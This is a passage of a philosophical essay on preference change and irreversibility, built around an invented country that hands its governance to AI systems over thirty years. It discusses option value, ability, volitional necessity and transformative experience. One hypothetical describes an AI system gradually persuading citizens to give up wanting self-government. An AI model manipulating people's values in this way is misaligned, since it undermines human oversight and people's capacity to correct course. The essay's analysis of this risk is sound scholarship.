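# Preference change and irreversibility: when people come to want the outcome they were changed by

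## The question and the terms it needs

Preference change is a change in what a person wants. Philosophers and economists study how it comes about, how a rational person should plan for it, and how to judge a life or a society after the people in it have come to want different things. The subject has practical importance for the AI transition, the period in which advanced AI takes over much of the work and decision-making that people now do. If the transition also changes what people value, they may end up content with an arrangement they would once have refused, and have no wish to undo it.

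In an invented case, a country gradually hands most of its public decisions to AI systems over thirty years. The systems set budgets, plan towns, allocate hospital places and draft laws. At the start, 80% of citizens say they would want to be able to take these decisions back. After thirty years, 5% say so. A simple majority could still restore human government through a referendum under the constitution, but no one calls for one.

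A lawyer could point to the referendum clause and say that the change is reversible, since the citizens are free to go back and simply prefer not to. A historian who had read the first survey could reply that the country will never go back, because the people who would have to vote for it no longer want even the possibility. Both would have the facts right, but they would disagree partly about what "irreversible" means and partly about whether the citizens' wishes in year one or in year thirty should count.

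### Preferences, values and endorsement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person or group prefers X to Y. It is comparative because it always concerns two things, such as human government and AI government, and subjective because it belongs to someone. The fall from 80% to 5% is therefore a fact about the citizens and does not settle which form of government is better.

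The survey question in the invented case is narrow, because wanting to be able to take decisions back is different from wanting to take them back. A patient who trusts her surgeon completely may still insist on her right to withdraw consent. Similarly, a citizen who is happy with the AI systems' budgets could still want the power to overrule them. By year thirty most citizens have lost the wish for that power too, although they could have kept it and still been content with the systems.

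Economists have often tried to infer preferences from what people choose. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference through choice alone, without reference to the mind. On that definition, thirty years without a referendum would show that the citizens prefer AI government. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the encyclopedia, and one objection is that people plainly have preferences between things they cannot choose between, such as the prizes in a lottery. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people who are asked directly may not report their preferences honestly, and that the wording of a question can influence the answer. A real country would need evidence from both choices and surveys. For the invented country, we can assume that the surveys are accurate and the citizens mean what they say.

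A person's values are the basic preferences and commitments from which their other preferences derive. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences out of values and reasons. A preference by itself only ranks two options, but someone who knows the person's values, such as health or beauty, can work out why the person ranked them that way. In their model of a decision, the person evaluates each option under each value separately, weighs the results against one another where possible, and then decides.

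Under the model, two different changes in the invented country's citizens would produce the same survey answer. One citizen still sees the worth of self-government in year thirty but now ranks it below convenience, which is a change in weights. Another no longer sees what was ever good about self-government. This second citizen has lost one of the things to be weighed, and would probably find it harder than the first to understand what worried the majority in year one.

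Endorsement is approval of an outcome, or of one's own values, by the person who lives with them. Franklin and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt: people can approve or disapprove of their own preferences, as when someone has racist instincts and wishes not to have them. They call a preference about one's preferences a meta-preference, and they add a further kind, a preference about how one's preferences are formed. Someone can therefore approve of an outcome but not of the process that produced it. A citizen in year thirty might like AI government, be glad that she likes it, and still object if she learned that a ministry had spent two decades cultivating that preference. Franklin and colleagues also caution that a weak meta-preference should not override a strongly held ordinary preference.

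The outcome can be judged from the earlier standpoint, using the values people held before the change, or from the later standpoint, using the values they hold after it. From the earlier standpoint, the country has lost something that four in five citizens meant to keep, but from the later standpoint, it has lost nothing that more than a few of them miss. The citizens of year one and the citizens of year thirty decide differently, so letting the citizens decide does not settle the matter. The designers of the AI systems face the same difficulty. Aligning a system with a person means making it act on that person's behalf, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it is unclear what this requires once the person's preferences change. A system that serves the preferences of year thirty may be serving preferences that its own conduct helped to produce, though how far present systems have such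 effects is an empirical question.

### New facts and new values

A person's preferences can change without a change in their values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing it, she may well stop preferring that toothpaste, even though she still wants healthy teeth. More generally, if a person would rather have X (the toothpaste) with Y (healthy teeth) than without it, then anything that makes Y more likely given X makes X more attractive to that person.

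A fundamental preference change is a change in someone's basic preferences that new information does not explain. The encyclopedia's example comes from Shakespeare's Benedick, who says that a man may love a meat in his youth and be unable to stand it when he is old. His taste can change even if he learns nothing new about the meat.

The fall from 80% to 5% could be either kind of change. Perhaps the citizens of year one wanted a say because they expected the AI systems to make blunders, and thirty years of good administration showed them that they had been too pessimistic. In that case, as in the toothpaste case, their beliefs changed but their values did not. Or perhaps they wanted a say because governing themselves mattered to them, and it no longer does. To help tell the two apart, we can ask what citizens would want if an audit showed that the AI systems were no better than the old ministries.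 Those whose preference rested on the systems' performance would want their power back, while those who had stopped caring about self-government might ask only for better systems.

Information can also cause a fundamental change, which complicates the test. A man who reads about a corruption scandal among the last human ministers might lose all interest in politics, including honest politics. The news caused the change but gave him no reason to stop valuing self-government as such. Applying the test therefore requires showing that what the citizens learned, together with the values they already had, supports the preference they ended up with, not just that they learned something.

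The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that fundamental change doesn't occur, because tastes are stable and apparent changes have other explanations. On their account, people who follow fashion always want social distinction, and only the clothes that confer it change. An economist who agrees could say that the citizens of the invented country always wanted security and free time, and learned that AI government supplies both. If that is right, the later citizens have the same basic wants as the earlier ones and better information, so there is no separate complaint to make from the earlier standpoint.

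Against the Stigler and Becker reading, the encyclopedia mentions that behaviour shifts with hormones and age, that most people remember their own tastes changing, and that self-restraint is hard to make sense of unless a person's motives can really change. A theorist can also redescribe almost any change of taste as a change of belief by adding hidden goods and hidden beliefs about them, but at some point these additions become less plausible than a change of taste. The reading is still worth trying first in any particular case, because people who have merely learned something can easily seem to have changed their values.

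### The option-value argument

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open because one may learn something before making it. The option-value argument about the AI transition is that nobody can foresee which arrangements will turn out well, so people should stay in control and avoid steps they cannot take back, rather than try to get everything right in advance. Then, if something goes wrong, they or their successors will notice and correct it. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, writes in *Claude's Constitution* that humanity does not have to get everything about the transition right, "but we do need to avoid irrecoverable mistakes." Anthropic wants people to oversee its models for a similar reason. Training is imperfect and a model could turn out to have harmful values, so people need to be able to find and correct such faults before they spread.

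A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much the possibility of correction affects the decision. Suppose the citizens of year one give AI government a 60% chance of going well, which they value at 10, and a 40% chance of going badly, which they value at −20. They value keeping human government at 0. If they can never go back, the expected value of switching to AI government is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so they should refuse. If they are certain to return to human government whenever things go badly, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so they should accept. The option to return is worth the difference, 8.

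Let r be the probability that people return if things go badly. The expected value becomes −2 + 8r, which is positive only when r is above one quarter. The value of r depends on whether people have the power to reverse the step and whether those who hold that power see a mistake that needs correcting. The argument addresses the first condition but assumes the second. In the invented country, people still have the power, but a referendum needs a majority and only 5% want even the option. If the bad outcome is the loss of self-government, r is close to zero and the expected value, by the standards of year one, is back near −2, so the referendum clause adds almost nothing.

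The argument still holds for some kinds of mistake. If the AI systems let the hospitals run out of medicine, people with almost any values would object, and the 5% might become a majority within a year. Correction fails when the mistake is a change of values or causes one, so that the people who could correct it no longer think it is wrong.

Critics raised a related objection in a debate about human extinction. The option-value argument in that debate is that civilisation should continue for now, because survivors can decide later whether it should, while extinction can't be undone. The essay *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* replies that the inhabitants of a very bad future would probably lack the ability or the motivation to end it. It quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most of the harm to come from futures controlled by indifferent or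 malicious agents, and Lukas Gloor, who objects that the argument secures good decisions only where careful and well-meaning people are already in charge. These writers have in mind futures much worse than the invented country, whose citizens are neither cruel nor powerless. Part of their objection still applies to it, because its citizens keep the ability to reverse course but lose the motivation, which is enough to prevent the correction.

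Defenders of the option-value argument can reasonably reply that one purpose of leaving decisions to later people is that they may know more, about morality as well as about the facts. If the citizens of year thirty have come to see that their parents overrated self-government, then their refusal to go back is a sound decision by people better placed to judge, and waiting was worthwhile. The argument therefore allows values to change, provided the changes leave people at least as able to recognise a mistake as they were before. Whether they do depends on how the values changed, which the survey figures alone cannot show.

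### Conversion and replacement

The survey figures also don't show who changed. Public opinion can move from 80% to 5% by conversion, when living people come to hold other values, or by replacement, when they die and a generation that grew up with other values takes their place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists habit, imitation and the influence of parents among the causes of preference change. Habit and imitation can convert an adult who has stopped following politics because her neighbours have. Parents and schools work mainly by replacement, as when a child who has never seen a contested election learns from them that government is something the systems do.

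In conversion, the same person has held both standpoints. She can remember wanting the power to overrule the systems, and an interviewer can ask her what changed her mind and whether the answer satisfies her. A citizen born in year five has no earlier view to consult, and nobody talked him out of one. It would be odd to tell him that his values are not really his own because his upbringing produced them, since everyone's values are produced that way, including those of the citizens of year one. Any complaint about his case would concern what the adults and the systems around him taught or left out.

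Replacement also changes who holds the option. One commenter on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* says the argument works best when the options kept open are one's own, though even then a person may lose her ideals or grow selfish. The commenter adds that humanity as a whole is a very different agent and may choose the opposite of what that person would. The citizens of year one who kept the referendum clause as a safeguard were relying partly on people who did not yet exist to use it as those citizens would have.

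Thirty years is too short for replacement to explain the whole fall. In a country where most people live to about eighty, roughly half of the voters in year thirty were children or unborn in year one. Suppose none of these newcomers wants to be able to take the decisions back. If the older half had kept its original views, 80% of that half would still want this, which is 40% of all voters. For the total to fall to 5%, support among the older half must have dropped to 10%. So at least seven in eight of the surviving citizens who once wanted it must have changed their minds. Over seventy or eighty years, replacement alone could produce the same fall to 5%.

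## What "irreversible" means when people could go back but do not want to

### The triviality objection

In one sense every event is irreversible, because time passes. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) gives the example of a man who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and never gets those hours back. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody can ever go back and use its oil during those years. If "irreversible" covers an afternoon of tennis as well as the extinction of a species, then a warning against irreversible steps in the AI transition applies to every step.

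Sunstein answers that people who warn of irreversible environmental harm usually mean one of two narrower things. Some mean the loss of option value, the value of keeping a choice open. Others mean the loss of a good that is different in kind from anything that could replace it, though not infinitely valuable. Neither applies to the lost afternoon, since another afternoon will usually do as well. But both apply to the invented country that hands its public decisions to AI systems. Its citizens might learn something that would make them want their power back, and good administration might not replace self-government. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, point out that compensation is different from substitution. A loaf of bread may compensate someone for losing a glass of water, but she will still be thirsty.

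The political theorist Kai Spiekermann also rejects the charge that the notion is empty. In *Irreversible loss* (2022), he argues for avoiding only some irreversible losses and gives three reasons to avoid them: to keep options open under uncertainty, to preserve goods that people care about beyond their own lifetimes, and perhaps to meet duties to future generations. In the abstract of an earlier talk, *Irreversible Losses* (2019), he compares the Great Barrier Reef with a local pond that someone fills in. The pond may be gone just as permanently, but few people would mourn it as they would the reef. He concludes that an account of irreversible loss also needs a theory of what will be valuable to later generations.

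A definition can also be too narrow. Given unlimited time, energy and resources, people could in principle undo almost anything, and then no change would be irreversible. Pols and Romijn try to avoid both extremes by making irreversibility relative to a party, which may be one person or the whole of humanity. On their definition, a change is irreversible for a party if three conditions hold:

- its effects will probably last for the party's lifetime or longer;
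- the party lacks the capacities and resources to undo them and cannot acquire them;
- the change destroys something that the party has reason to regard as having no substitute, or creates something that it has reason to regard as having no equivalent.

A new law can therefore be irreversible for a citizen but reversible for the government that passed it. In year thirty, the 5% who still want the power to overrule the AI systems cannot restore it by themselves, so the change may well be irreversible for them even if the electorate could reverse it.

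Scientists often leave "irreversible" undefined. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 91 articles that made substantive use of these concepts and found that 74.7% gave no explicit definition. Specialists may understand one another without a definition, but people arguing in public about the AI transition can easily misunderstand each other if one side means that going back is impossible and the other means that nobody will try.

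### Five obstacles to going back

People may not return to an earlier arrangement because it is impossible, because it would take too much money or effort, because nobody knows how any more, because they could but do not want to, or because they are unable to want to.

Extinction is the standard example of a change that cannot be reversed. Buhr and colleagues call such a change categorically irreversible. They distinguish it from a change that is irreversible only relative to human concerns, such as damage that nature might repair long after everyone affected has died. As long as there are people, the loss of human government is unlikely to be categorically irreversible.

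Going back might still cost too much. Suppose that rebuilding the ministries would take a tenth of national income for five years. Whether that is prohibitive depends partly on who has to pay. Pols and Romijn describe 99-year leases under which the government of Tanzania gave land to foreign investors. The country may outlast the leases, but the farmers who used the land will not, and they cannot get it back. Whether the cost is prohibitive also depends on what people want, so an economist who reports that going back "costs too much" is describing preferences as well as prices. Citizens who prize self-government might give up a tenth of their income for it, while their children might refuse to give up a hundredth.

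Know-how can disappear even while money is plentiful. Pols and Romijn note that when the last speaker of a language dies, all of humanity may be unable to reverse the loss. People can also lose the ability to do something without forgetting how it is done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) discusses a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down a slope but could apparently still teach others to. An official who was 40 in year one of the invented country will be 70 in year thirty. She may no longer have the strength to run a hospital board, but she could train someone who does. By year fifty she would be 90, with few colleagues left, and the country might have to relearn much of the work from records and by trial and error.

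Now suppose that the country has the money, the trained officials and the referendum clause, but 95% of its citizens do not want to use them. They could go back if they changed their minds, but some of them may be unable to change their minds. Whether that makes them unable to go back depends on what it means to be able to do something.

### Would they succeed if they tried?

The lawyer who called the change reversible was treating a change as reversible if people who tried to undo it would succeed. Philosophers call the general version of this idea the conditional analysis of ability, which holds that a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The analysis gives the right answer for most ordinary actions, and it explains how someone can have an ability that she never uses. The change in the invented country counts as reversible under this definition, because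 a majority that voted to restore human government would get it.

The analysis fails in two ways. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses still had the ability to make it. Similarly, one failed referendum, held during a storm that kept half the voters at home, would not show that the country was unable to go back. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Romy Jaster's account deals with this problem by requiring success in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which the person intends to act.

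Keith Lehrer's 1968 counterexample is more serious for the lawyer. A man is offered a bowl of small round red sweets, but he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. His arm works and the bowl is within reach, so the conditional "if he chose to take one, he would" is true. But he cannot choose to, so he still lacks the ability to take one. Lehrer says he is "utterly unable to touch one."

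Several philosophers have tried to repair the analysis. Donald Davidson replaced trying with desires and beliefs, so that a person can do something intentionally if she does it whenever she has desires and beliefs that make it reasonable. The encyclopedia's objection is that the man's inability to have the desire is exactly his problem. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan 2016) proposes that someone can do a thing if there is some practically available action such that, if she tries to do that action, she does the thing. This explains how a person can have an ability that she would exercise only indirectly. For example, the man might be able to take a sweet by first seeing a therapist. But according to the encyclopedia, the proposal does not explain what makes choosing a sweet practically available to most people and not to him.

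Another response is to accept two kinds of ability, so that the man can take the sweet in the non-psychological sense but not in the psychological sense. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that this rescues the conditional analysis, because our ordinary notion of ability seems to include both requirements. The distinction does help with the disagreement between the lawyer and the historian. The lawyer means that no external obstacle would stop the citizens. The historian may mean that the citizens could not bring themselves to try, but he needs more evidence for that than a survey in which they say they do not want to.

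### What people cannot bring themselves to do

Lehrer's man has something like an illness, and most citizens of the invented country are presumably healthy. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005), Harry Frankfurt describes an inability that healthy people also have. He calls an action unthinkable for a person when she has the power and skill to do it but cannot bring herself to. She may even judge that she ought to do it and then find that she can't. He uses the term volitional necessities for these limits that a person's own will places on what she can choose. They come from what she cannot help caring about. Parents, for instance, do not usually love their children because they have weighed the children's merits, and they could not stop by deciding to.

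Frankfurt's own example of such a constraint is Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other. *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift*, an essay on addiction, explains that how much Luther cared stopped him from acting otherwise, although he knew that in one sense he was quite able to.

A phobia and a volitional necessity both prevent a person from choosing, but she is likely to regard them differently. The man with the phobia may wish to be rid of it, while Luther presumably did not wish to care less about his convictions. For Frankfurt this difference decides whether the person is free. He thinks someone who acts on the desire she wants to act on, with no conflict at any level, has as much freedom as we can conceive of. He adds that it doesn't matter how she came to be that way, even if the cause was chance or something else outside her control.

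Suppose that in year thirty a citizen of the invented country is as unable to vote for human ministers as Luther was to recant, and is wholeheartedly glad of it. By Frankfurt's standard she is free, even though she is unable to want to go back. So an outcome could be both irreversible and freely accepted. A critic who thinks that decades of persuasion by a ministry would undermine her freedom must reject Frankfurt's claim that the history of her desires is irrelevant, and must say which histories undermine freedom.

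### Whether a whole society can be unable to want something

Frankfurt writes mainly about individuals, but he thinks some volitional necessities are close to universal. People cannot help caring about staying alive, avoiding crippling injury, keeping some contact with others, and escaping endless boredom. He attributes these concerns to human nature rather than social habit. Self-government is not among his examples, and plenty of people have lived without it. If the citizens of the invented country became unable to want it, their upbringing and experience would have made them so.

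Societies seem to acquire such limits. Most people in countries that once had slavery probably could not bring themselves to vote for its return, whatever economic benefits they were promised, and few would need to think about it first. Frankfurt treats not needing to deliberate as a mark of the unthinkable. He thinks something is already wrong with a person who has to deliberate about whether to destroy the world to avoid a scratched finger.

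Unlike a person, a society tries to do something only when enough of its members act together, so whether it is able to go back depends on its rules as well as on its members' minds. If a referendum needs more than half of the votes cast and everyone votes, the country is unable to go back once half of its voters cannot bring themselves to vote for it, even if the other half could be persuaded. If the constitution required two-thirds, just over one-third of voters would be enough to prevent a return.

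The fall from 80% to 5% does not show how many citizens are unable to vote for human ministers again. Perhaps 90% are merely unwilling and would reconsider after a scandal, or perhaps 60% could never do it. A serious public debate could help show whether people weigh the proposal or cannot treat it as an option at all. This test is imperfect, because someone who has never had to think about a question can look much like someone who is unable to. Citizens who could not vote for human government today might still be able to reach that vote by an indirect route of the kind Mandelkern and colleagues describe. The country might run a few towns without the AI systems, let people live there, and hold the vote in ten years. But it would need enough people who wanted to start the experiment.

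A society's inability may also be less permanent than a person's. Frankfurt allows that people can make love more or less likely to develop, though they cannot simply decide to love, and a society constantly gains new members whose attachments are not yet fixed. Under Pols and Romijn's definition, the effects of an irreversible change must last for the party's lifetime, which for a country could be centuries. Thirty years of unwillingness to go back is weak evidence that the effects will last that long, unless the arrangement also shapes what each new generation learns to want.

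### A forest that shrinks by vote

A society can stop returning to its past even if its members are still able to want it. In *Neutrality, nature, and intergenerational justice*, Clark (2020) imagines a reasonably just society with a 100-acre forest. The citizens vote, by a large majority or even unanimously, to clear one acre for a basketball factory. The next year they clear another for a museum. Eventually 50 acres remain, and every decision was fair by the usual standards of liberal justice. Clark uses the case to argue about what the living owe to future people, but it also shows how a series of small free choices can lead to a result that nobody chose as a whole.

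Clark follows Elizabeth Ellis, who says that in disputes over developing land, the developers' victories are permanent and the conservationists' temporary. Citizens who vote to clear an acre for a factory are unlikely to demolish the factory later, because it provides jobs, but an acre they vote to keep can still be cleared under a later proposal.

Some environmental damage is irreversible for technological reasons, as when a species dies out. Clark argues that psychology also contributes. People take the conditions they first met as their baseline, so someone who has only known 50 acres of forest regards that as normal. People also care more about preventing a loss than about making an equal gain, and they adapt to the smaller forest without noticing a decline in their wellbeing.

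A moving baseline can block a return. In an invented example, suppose everyone values an acre of forest at 1 as a gain and 2 as a loss, and the factory that replaced it at 1.5 as a gain and 3 as a loss. Residents who remember the acre still feel its absence as a loss and see the factory as a gain. They would give up the factory to restore the acre, since 2 is more than 1.5. Residents born later see the acre as a possible gain and giving up the factory as a loss. They would refuse, since 1 is less than 3. The two generations disagree only because they start from different baselines.

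The later residents could go back but do not want to, and their basic values may not have changed, since they might love forests as much as their grandparents did. Clark's mechanism therefore applies more widely than a change of values, because it requires only ordinary psychology and the passage of time. In the invented country, each transfer of a decision to the AI systems could have the same effect. People who grew up with AI-planned towns would treat them as normal and compare the next proposal with those towns, not with the arrangements of year one.

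Clark acknowledges that the claim of irreversibility is contested and that she does not fully defend it. A baseline makes a return less likely, but there is some evidence that it does not rule one out. Buhr and colleagues note that the United Nations Decade on Ecosystem Restoration, which began in 2021, aims partly to reverse the degradation of ecosystems. So people sometimes try to recover conditions that many of them never experienced, perhaps because scientists and older residents kept a record of them.

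### The dilemma

In the forest and in the invented country, the people who could undo a change do not think there is anything to undo. Someone has to decide whether they have suffered an irreversible loss, and neither the earlier nor the later standpoint seems fit to do so. The argument has five premises:

1. To call a change an irreversible loss is to judge, among other things, that what people gave up was worth having and that nothing has replaced it.
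2. That judgement depends on somebody's values.
3. When the change has altered people's values, the earlier and later standpoints can give opposite judgements, and one of them has to decide.
4. If the later standpoint decides, anyone who can change what people want can stop a change from counting as an irreversible loss.
5. If the earlier standpoint decides, lasting moral progress counts as an irreversible loss whenever people beforehand would have opposed it.

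Since neither result is acceptable, neither standpoint can be the one that decides.

Suppose an AI company promises never to impose an irreversible loss on anyone, then introduces a system that takes over a country's public decisions and gradually persuades the citizens that they never needed to make them. From the later standpoint, which uses the citizens' new values, they have lost nothing valuable, so the company has kept its promise. A sufficiently persuasive company could keep its promise this way whatever it did. Under the simple definition of reversibility, the company has not broken its promise either, because the citizens would still succeed in going back if they tried.

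The abolition of slavery shows the problem with judging a change by the values people held before it. Where law and leading opinion treated slavery as a proper institution, abolition took away something that the people in power prized and thought irreplaceable. Their descendants will not bring it back and probably couldn't bring themselves to. By the earlier values, this is an irreversible loss. If we judge by those values, the slaveholders have the same complaint as the citizens of year one, and a policy of avoiding irreversible losses would have protected slavery.

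One objection is that enslaved people also lived in that society, and if the earlier standpoint includes their values, it may well support abolition. This is a good reason not to treat the earlier standpoint as a single opinion. It also applies to the invented country, where 20% of citizens did not want the power to take decisions back even in year one. But the slaveholding society did not give enslaved people's wishes equal weight. Counting them equally seems right, but it corrects the earlier standpoint with a moral principle that the society's most powerful members rejected, so the judgement no longer rests on the earlier standpoint alone.

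Another response is to reject the second premise by appealing to normative realism, the view that some things matter whatever anyone wants. If realism is true, slavery was never worth preserving, and self-government may be worth having even if nobody misses it. Pols and Romijn's definition leaves room for this view, since it depends on what a party has reason to regard as irreplaceable, which may differ from what the party actually regards that way. Frankfurt, by contrast, thinks that nothing is important to a person except through what she cares about. Even if realism is true, the citizens of year one and year thirty could each claim to see what really matters, and the realist would still have to show which of them was right.

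### Separating irreversibility from its badness

Another reply to the first premise is that it combines the factual question of whether people are able to undo a change with the ethical question of whether the change was bad. Pols and Romijn say that an irreversible change need not be a harm, and mention education as a possible example of an irreversible improvement. Spiekermann's comparison of the reef and the pond also supports separating the two questions, since two losses can be equally permanent without being equally bad. On this view, abolition may be irreversible, and it would be good if it were.

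The reply removes much of the difficulty about moral progress. It also helps with the case of the persuasive company, as long as ability includes psychological ability. If the company made the citizens unable even to want their power back, it made the change harder to reverse and broke a promise to avoid irreversible steps. The citizens' contentment would not excuse this, though contentment that results from lost options raises further problems.

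However, the reply works completely only if "irreversible" has a purely descriptive sense. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. The question arises for social changes because people must decide what counts as having gone back. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, says that a loss can be irreparable either because nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs or because what can be done is not enough. Suppose the invented country restores its ministers and elections, but the ministers approve whatever the AI systems recommend. The citizens of year thirty might call that a full return, while those of year one would probably say it wasn't enough, even though both groups would agree about the facts.

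The reply also creates a problem for the case where citizens could go back but do not want to. The change is reversible because they are able to go back, however unlikely they are to do so. But the option-value argument depends on the chance that they will go back, which in the earlier calculation had to exceed one quarter to justify the switch to AI government. If the citizens are certain to keep the power to return, but there is only a 2% chance that a majority will ever want to use it, the switch is still reversible, but it would be misleading to give that as a reason to go ahead.

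It is therefore better to describe the ability to return and the likelihood of returning separately, and to say for whom each holds. The reply is right that neither settles whether a change was bad. Abolition is a success partly because people are very unlikely to bring back slavery. The citizens of year thirty may be just as unlikely to take back their government, but whether that is a success or a loss depends on how valuable self-government was, which the earlier and later citizens still dispute.

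## Transformative experience: choosing before one can judge the result

The earlier calculation for the invented country assumed that the citizens of year one could put a value on AI government. But they had never lived under it, and living under it would change what they cared about. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues that people face this difficulty in some of the most important choices of their lives. They cannot know how good an outcome would be for them until they have chosen it, and by then they may judge it by different preferences.

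### Two ways an experience can change a person

An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. Paul borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, an Australian spread, cannot learn its taste from a description. Telling her that it resembles Marmite helps only if she has tasted Marmite.

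An experience is personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be the person who has it, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time teaches a person what it tastes like, but rarely changes her in this way. A transformative experience in the strict sense changes her personally and also teaches her something she could learn only by having the experience. This new knowledge often causes the change in preferences.

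Paul (2019), in her *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, illustrates transformative experience with an offer from Dracula. You have one chance to become a vampire, and you have prepared by talking to vampires, including a friend who hesitated before he accepted. He is sure you will be happy, but he says only a vampire can understand the value of being one. You can't find out what the life is like while you are human, however much research you do, and if you accept, you will care about different things. Paul thinks having a child, joining the military and emigrating can have the same structure.

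### Why the couple cannot do the sum

Paul's main case is a couple deciding whether to have their first child. They follow the usual advice to imagine life with and without a child and ask which they would prefer. Under the standard model of rational choice, they must estimate how good each possible outcome would be, multiply that value by the outcome's probability, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the higher total.

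For this couple, the value of an outcome depends mainly on what it would be like to live it. But they cannot know what it is like to have a child of their own until they have one. They cannot know which feelings and desires the child will cause in them, or how intense these will be, so they have no rationally acceptable value to put into the sum. If they guess right, they are only lucky. They cannot rationally choose to remain childless by this method either, because that option must also be compared with parenthood. *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls this the argument from radical ignorance.

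Decision theorists have rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. Maximin, for example, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Paul replies that such rules still require the chooser to assign values to the outcomes. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use maximin to choose steak over an odd seafood dish because she has eaten good and bad seafood before. A visitor to Australia who has never tasted anything like Vegemite can't use it to decide whether to have Vegemite at breakfast. She can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible outcomes, but she doesn't know how delicious or disgusting it would be.

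The conclusion applies only to people who choose based on what the outcome would be like for them. In *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, Villiger (2024) identifies three assumptions behind it: that people's utilities are real mental states they consult when they deliberate, that what an outcome is like matters to the choice, and that people must find out what it is like by imagining it. Economists who treat utilities as a summary of someone's choices reject the first assumption. On their view, the couple choose rationally as long as their preferences are consistent.

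Personal transformation causes a separate problem. In a symposium on Paul's book, Krister Bykvist describes it as the question of whether to consult one's present, career-minded self or the family-minded parent one would become. Even a couple who could foresee everything about parenthood would have to answer this question, and any answer has to weigh earlier preferences against later ones.

### Choosing in order to find out

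Paul proposes that people should choose or avoid a transformative experience because of what it would reveal. The couple would ask whether they want to discover who they would become as parents, even if they turn out not to enjoy parenthood. She thinks they can answer this rationally, because they can want to find something out without knowing what they will find.

According to Villiger, few philosophers have accepted this proposal. If the unknown experience of parenthood might be good or bad enough to outweigh everything the couple know, it might also outweigh the value of discovery. And if the value of discovery lies in how the discovery feels, they cannot know that in advance either. The proposal also doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options, such as having a child and emigrating, since both would reveal something.

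Curiosity about who one would become is even less persuasive as a reason for a public decision. A citizen might reasonably accept AI government for herself out of curiosity, but if she votes for it on those grounds, she also experiments on her neighbours and their children, who may not share her curiosity.

### Opting, converting and drifting

Edna Ullmann-Margalit described a similar limit on rational choice decades before Paul's book. *Big Decisions* (2006) compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. An earlier version of the essay, *Opting* (1984/85), explains that a "small" decision is one between options that a person has no reason to rank, such as two identical sweets. The big decisions that Ullmann-Margalit calls opting have four features: the choice is likely to transform the core of the person's beliefs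 and desires, it is irrevocable, the person knows both of these things when choosing, and the rejected option stays with them afterwards as a standard by which they may judge their life.

Ullmann-Margalit calls a decision irrevocable when going back is impossible or prohibitively difficult. She adds that going back may not even make sense, since the person who would go back is no longer the person who chose. Someone can wish to be her earlier self only as she might wish to be someone else, such as a Rothschild. On this view, if the invented country restored its ministries in year thirty, it would recover its institutions but not the electorate that once valued them. This seems too strong as a general claim, because ten years after returning home, an emigrant may be much as she was before she left. But the argument does show why restoring an arrangement may not restore the people who wanted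 it.

Ullmann-Margalit argues that whether an act is rational depends on the beliefs and desires of the person who does it. Opting replaces many of those beliefs and desires together, in ways the person cannot predict. The person therefore has to use their present standards to choose between lives in which they will have different ones. Ullmann-Margalit thinks there may be no optimal choice for people who opt, but she doesn't conclude that they are irrational, and she thinks they might still choose reasonably.

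Ullmann-Margalit contrasts opting with converting and drifting. Someone converting knows her life is about to change but does not feel she has a choice, and afterwards she condemns her old life as wrong. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that the Apostles were converts in this sense. (This sense is narrower than the conversion contrasted earlier with generational replacement, which included anyone who came to hold different values.) Someone drifting knows she is making decisions but does not realise they are big ones. She takes one small step after another and sees only in retrospect that they determined how her life went. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who describe people becoming locked into a career or marriage without ever definitely deciding on it.

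The invented country drifted, much as Clark's society did when it cleared its forest acre by acre. Its citizens handed over one kind of decision after another and never had to decide whether they wanted to live under AI government. Paul's couple know that they face a momentous choice and can worry about it, but a drifting electorate has no occasion to. People are also less likely to keep thinking about an option they never consciously rejected. A citizen born in year twenty did not turn down self-government and has no particular reason to compare her life with it.

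Ullmann-Margalit speculates that people find opting so hard that they sometimes bring themselves to see one option as inevitable, which makes the choice feel more like a conversion. Similarly, if politicians persuaded the citizens of year one that AI government was inevitable, the citizens might stop comparing it with the alternative.

### Treating unknown values as ordinary uncertainty

Richard Pettigrew replies to Paul that people can be uncertain about their own utilities just as they are about the weather. They can collect evidence about how others came to value an experience, assign probabilities to the ways they might value it themselves, and calculate expected utility as usual. Ruth Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, makes a similar argument about Mike May, who regained partial sight after 43 years of blindness. Before the operation, he could have assigned probabilities to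 finding sight thrilling and to finding it confusing and depressing. He had been thrilled and depressed before, so he could give each outcome a rough value.

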